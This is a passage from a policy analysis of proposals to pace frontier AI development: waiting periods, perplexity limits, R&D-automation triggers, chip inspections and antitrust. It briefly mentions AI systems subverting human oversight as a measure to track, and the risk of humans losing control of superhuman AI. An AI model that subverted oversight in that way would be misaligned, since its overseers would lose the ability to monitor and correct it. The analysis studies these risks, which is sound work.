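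Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model. In its forecasting model, the wait delays full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, but all are well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

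Even this may be generous, because Amodei's rule would cover only models that are significantly more capable. A company could train ten modest updates instead of one large one and argue that none qualified. The exemption for safety work is another weak point. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes of the 14-day rule that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could reasonably count as both safety and capabilities research. Otherwise, the rule is fairly easy to check from inside, since an evaluator could use the company's logs to see which model its researchers had used and when.

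Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It says it wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. But postponing a training run does little to slow research if the researchers and their agents keep working. Smaller experiments have continued, so the run will start with better methods than it would have had in November. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

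### A limit on how well models predict text

A threshold needs a measure of capability, and Pachocki proposed one on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it has not seen. If the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

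log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. The table converts OpenAI's figures into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

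| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What the model could newly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully step by step |
| A later OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

OpenAI measured these scores on its own codebase, so the proposed metric for general intelligence currently measures how well a model predicts code.

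Pachocki wants companies to agree on a perplexity limit that none of them will pass until they can monitor their models better. One possible condition for passing it is finding a replacement for the current method, which relies on reading the reasoning that models write down. He worries most about automated pretraining research. He thinks AI could produce a rush of discoveries there, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027, and that safety research would probably not keep up. The limit would apply whether a person or a machine made the discovery, so nobody would have to measure how automated the research was.

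The main weakness is that perplexity reflects only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but have similar scores, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, though a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may hide some improvement. Yet METR's time horizon rose about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score could have allowed most of the progress that made coding agents useful.

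Pachocki acknowledges this problem and several others. Companies use different test texts, and nobody knows the lowest possible score, so a tiny improvement near that floor might represent a large jump in ability. OpenAI's figures also come from private code, so outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Microsoft has shown that comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same text, using the same tokens, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. But a company under a legal limit would have an incentive to cheat, for example by training a model on text unlike the test so that its score understated its abilities.

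The proposal is also unfinished. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he does not specify who would verify that companies had met the conditions for going further.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on his idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which they published hours after Amodei's second essay. They argue that people might lose control even of a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They therefore want to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence, though the limit could rise as safety methods improve. Companies would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold,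 and the first test would be whether people can still monitor the model.

OpenAI does not name a regulator or a penalty, while Amodei wants a regulator but has not said how it should measure capability. The two proposals could be combined, since Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI, and OpenAI's principles do not rule out a waiting period.

### Coding gains as a trigger

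A limit could take effect only once AI speeds up AI research by some agreed amount. The share of code that AI writes would be a bad trigger, because it can rise without research getting faster.

Anthropic published a better candidate in September. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Claude was "leading" about 26% of the company's research and development tasks, up from none in February. "Leading" meant that Claude could carry out a complex task from start to finish on a simple instruction, with a person supervising. Anthropic said that any leading developer could regularly publish such figures using a public method. But a version of Claude graded the tasks before people checked the results, and the figure does not show whether those tasks had been holding up research. If a company had to slow down when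 the share reached 50%, it would also have a reason to classify more tasks as led by people.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues recommend tracking several measures at once, including how researchers divide their time, how much research spending goes to capital rather than labour, and how often AI systems subvert human oversight. A company would find it harder to distort all of these in the same direction. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants the government to receive reports on how much of the self-improvement loop companies have automated, according to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*.

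METR's work at Anthropic came closest to measuring the speed-up itself, and its results show how hard it would be to set a legal limit on it. The confidence interval for the pace of progress in the company's models ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace. If a law took effect at 2 times, nobody could say with confidence whether Anthropic had reached that threshold. The law would also have to separate AI's contribution from other causes. METR credits AI with most of Anthropic's current acceleration, but Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, with automation playing a smaller part. A rule about automated research might therefore restrain Anthropic but not OpenAI, although both were moving faster.

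Measurements of past progress are also slow to show a speedup. Suppose a limit takes effect when a company's average pace over 12 months is twice its old pace. If the pace suddenly triples, the average takes six months to reach the trigger. In those six months, the company makes as much progress as it used to make in 18 months.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress avoids this delay, because it applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Acting on expectations makes sense when waiting for proof could take too long. But the company making the forecast is also the one that would have to act, and a less careful company could avoid acting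 by forecasting a smaller speed-up. Reaching a threshold also doesn't necessarily slow a company down. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for self-improvement, according to Diario TI, and released it anyway.

Evidence about coding would work better as a trigger for inspections than for a halt. If the alarm were false, an inspection would take some of the company's staff time and teach the evaluators something about its research.

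### Chips that inspectors can count

Anthropic says that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced companies in several countries to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex process of arms control. The comparison with nuclear weapons suggests that limits on the largest training runs could be enforced. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to produce and can be measured by inspectors. A frontier model also needs things that are hard to make or hide: huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres large enough for satellites to see. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that tracking compute and energy use could help a lot.

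The comparison works less well once the chips are running. The same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or run experiments, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were being used for as well as where they were. Denain and Wu found that final training runs use only a small share of the computing, so monitoring only those runs would miss most of the research.

Much of the rest consists of experiments, and agents have done best at small ones. In Anthropic's alignment study, for example, each training run took less than two hours. A large data centre could run thousands of similar experiments among its ordinary work, and an inspector outside the building would probably not notice. As agents get better at coding, more progress may come from these small experiments, which are the hardest kind of research to detect.

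How much hidden experiments matter depends on σ, the elasticity that also determines whether an intelligence explosion is possible. If σ is low, researchers need large experiments to make progress, and inspectors who counted chips would have a good chance of catching a serious violation. If σ is high, enough automated researchers could make rapid progress with a small, hidden share of the chips. An explosion would then be more likely, and a limit on compute would be much harder to enforce.

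Inspectors would have even more trouble with algorithms, since a better training method may be only a few lines of code. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on compute. If software efficiency triples each year, after two years a training run at the limit will produce a model that would take nine times the compute today. To keep capability constant, regulators would have to lower the limit by two thirds every year. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks perplexity is a better basis for pacing than compute alone, partly for this reason.

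Biological weapons may be a closer parallel than nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them but has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union signed it while building an enormous secret programme, partly under the cover of civilian laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, in part to protect companies' confidential information. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's report. Within one country, evaluators can sign confidentiality agreements and work inside the company. Chinese inspectors at Anthropic, or American ones at Moonshot, seem much less likely to get employee-like access.

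### Who writes the rules

Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would favour it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules in its own interest, often to keep out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made a similar charge against the second essay. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he says that the leading companies can afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules. He adds that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

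Anthropic's lobbying has given the critics some evidence. A draft bill that leaked in October, which the company had been promoting in Congress, would have overridden state laws on AI. One of Anthropic's lobbyists then promised to revise it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says the company's lobbying aims for minimal oversight despite Amodei's essays. In the second essay, Amodei writes that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from being sued for the harm they cause. If Anthropic's lobbyists now take both positions too, it will be harder to argue that the company only wants rules that suit it.

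Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, so a small start-up would not need lawyers to comply with it. But a well-funded company just behind the leaders would face the rules as soon as it caught up. In response to the charge of regulatory capture, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that capture usually happens over years and behind closed doors, while the debate over AI is happening in front of a public that largely distrusts the industry. A company can also benefit from a necessary rule, so its motive alone does not determine whether the rule is good.

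The companies' sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity than their written statements. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, which Amodei says probably used up much of a several-month lead. It has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman says OpenAI suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. It also published its perplexity scores, which competitors can use to judge its progress.

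Sceptics can object that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run or will see the new one. Tech Trenches raises this objection but believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic has also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The delays so far have lasted weeks or a few months, and much of the work done in them, such as preventing theft of the weights, also protects the companies' own property.

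Companies that agree to slow down together might break American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A pact to delay better models could look like such an agreement. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that competition on price would endanger the public. Agreements between competitors are suspect partly because of cases like the one American carmakers settled in 1969, in which the government had accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

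Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Companies can lobby together for a law, and each can slow down or publish its measurements on its own. Altman says they have also agreed to set safety standards under the White House accord. An agreement to test models in the same way is much easier to defend in court than an agreement to release them later, so a shared limit on the pace of development would probably need explicit permission from Congress.
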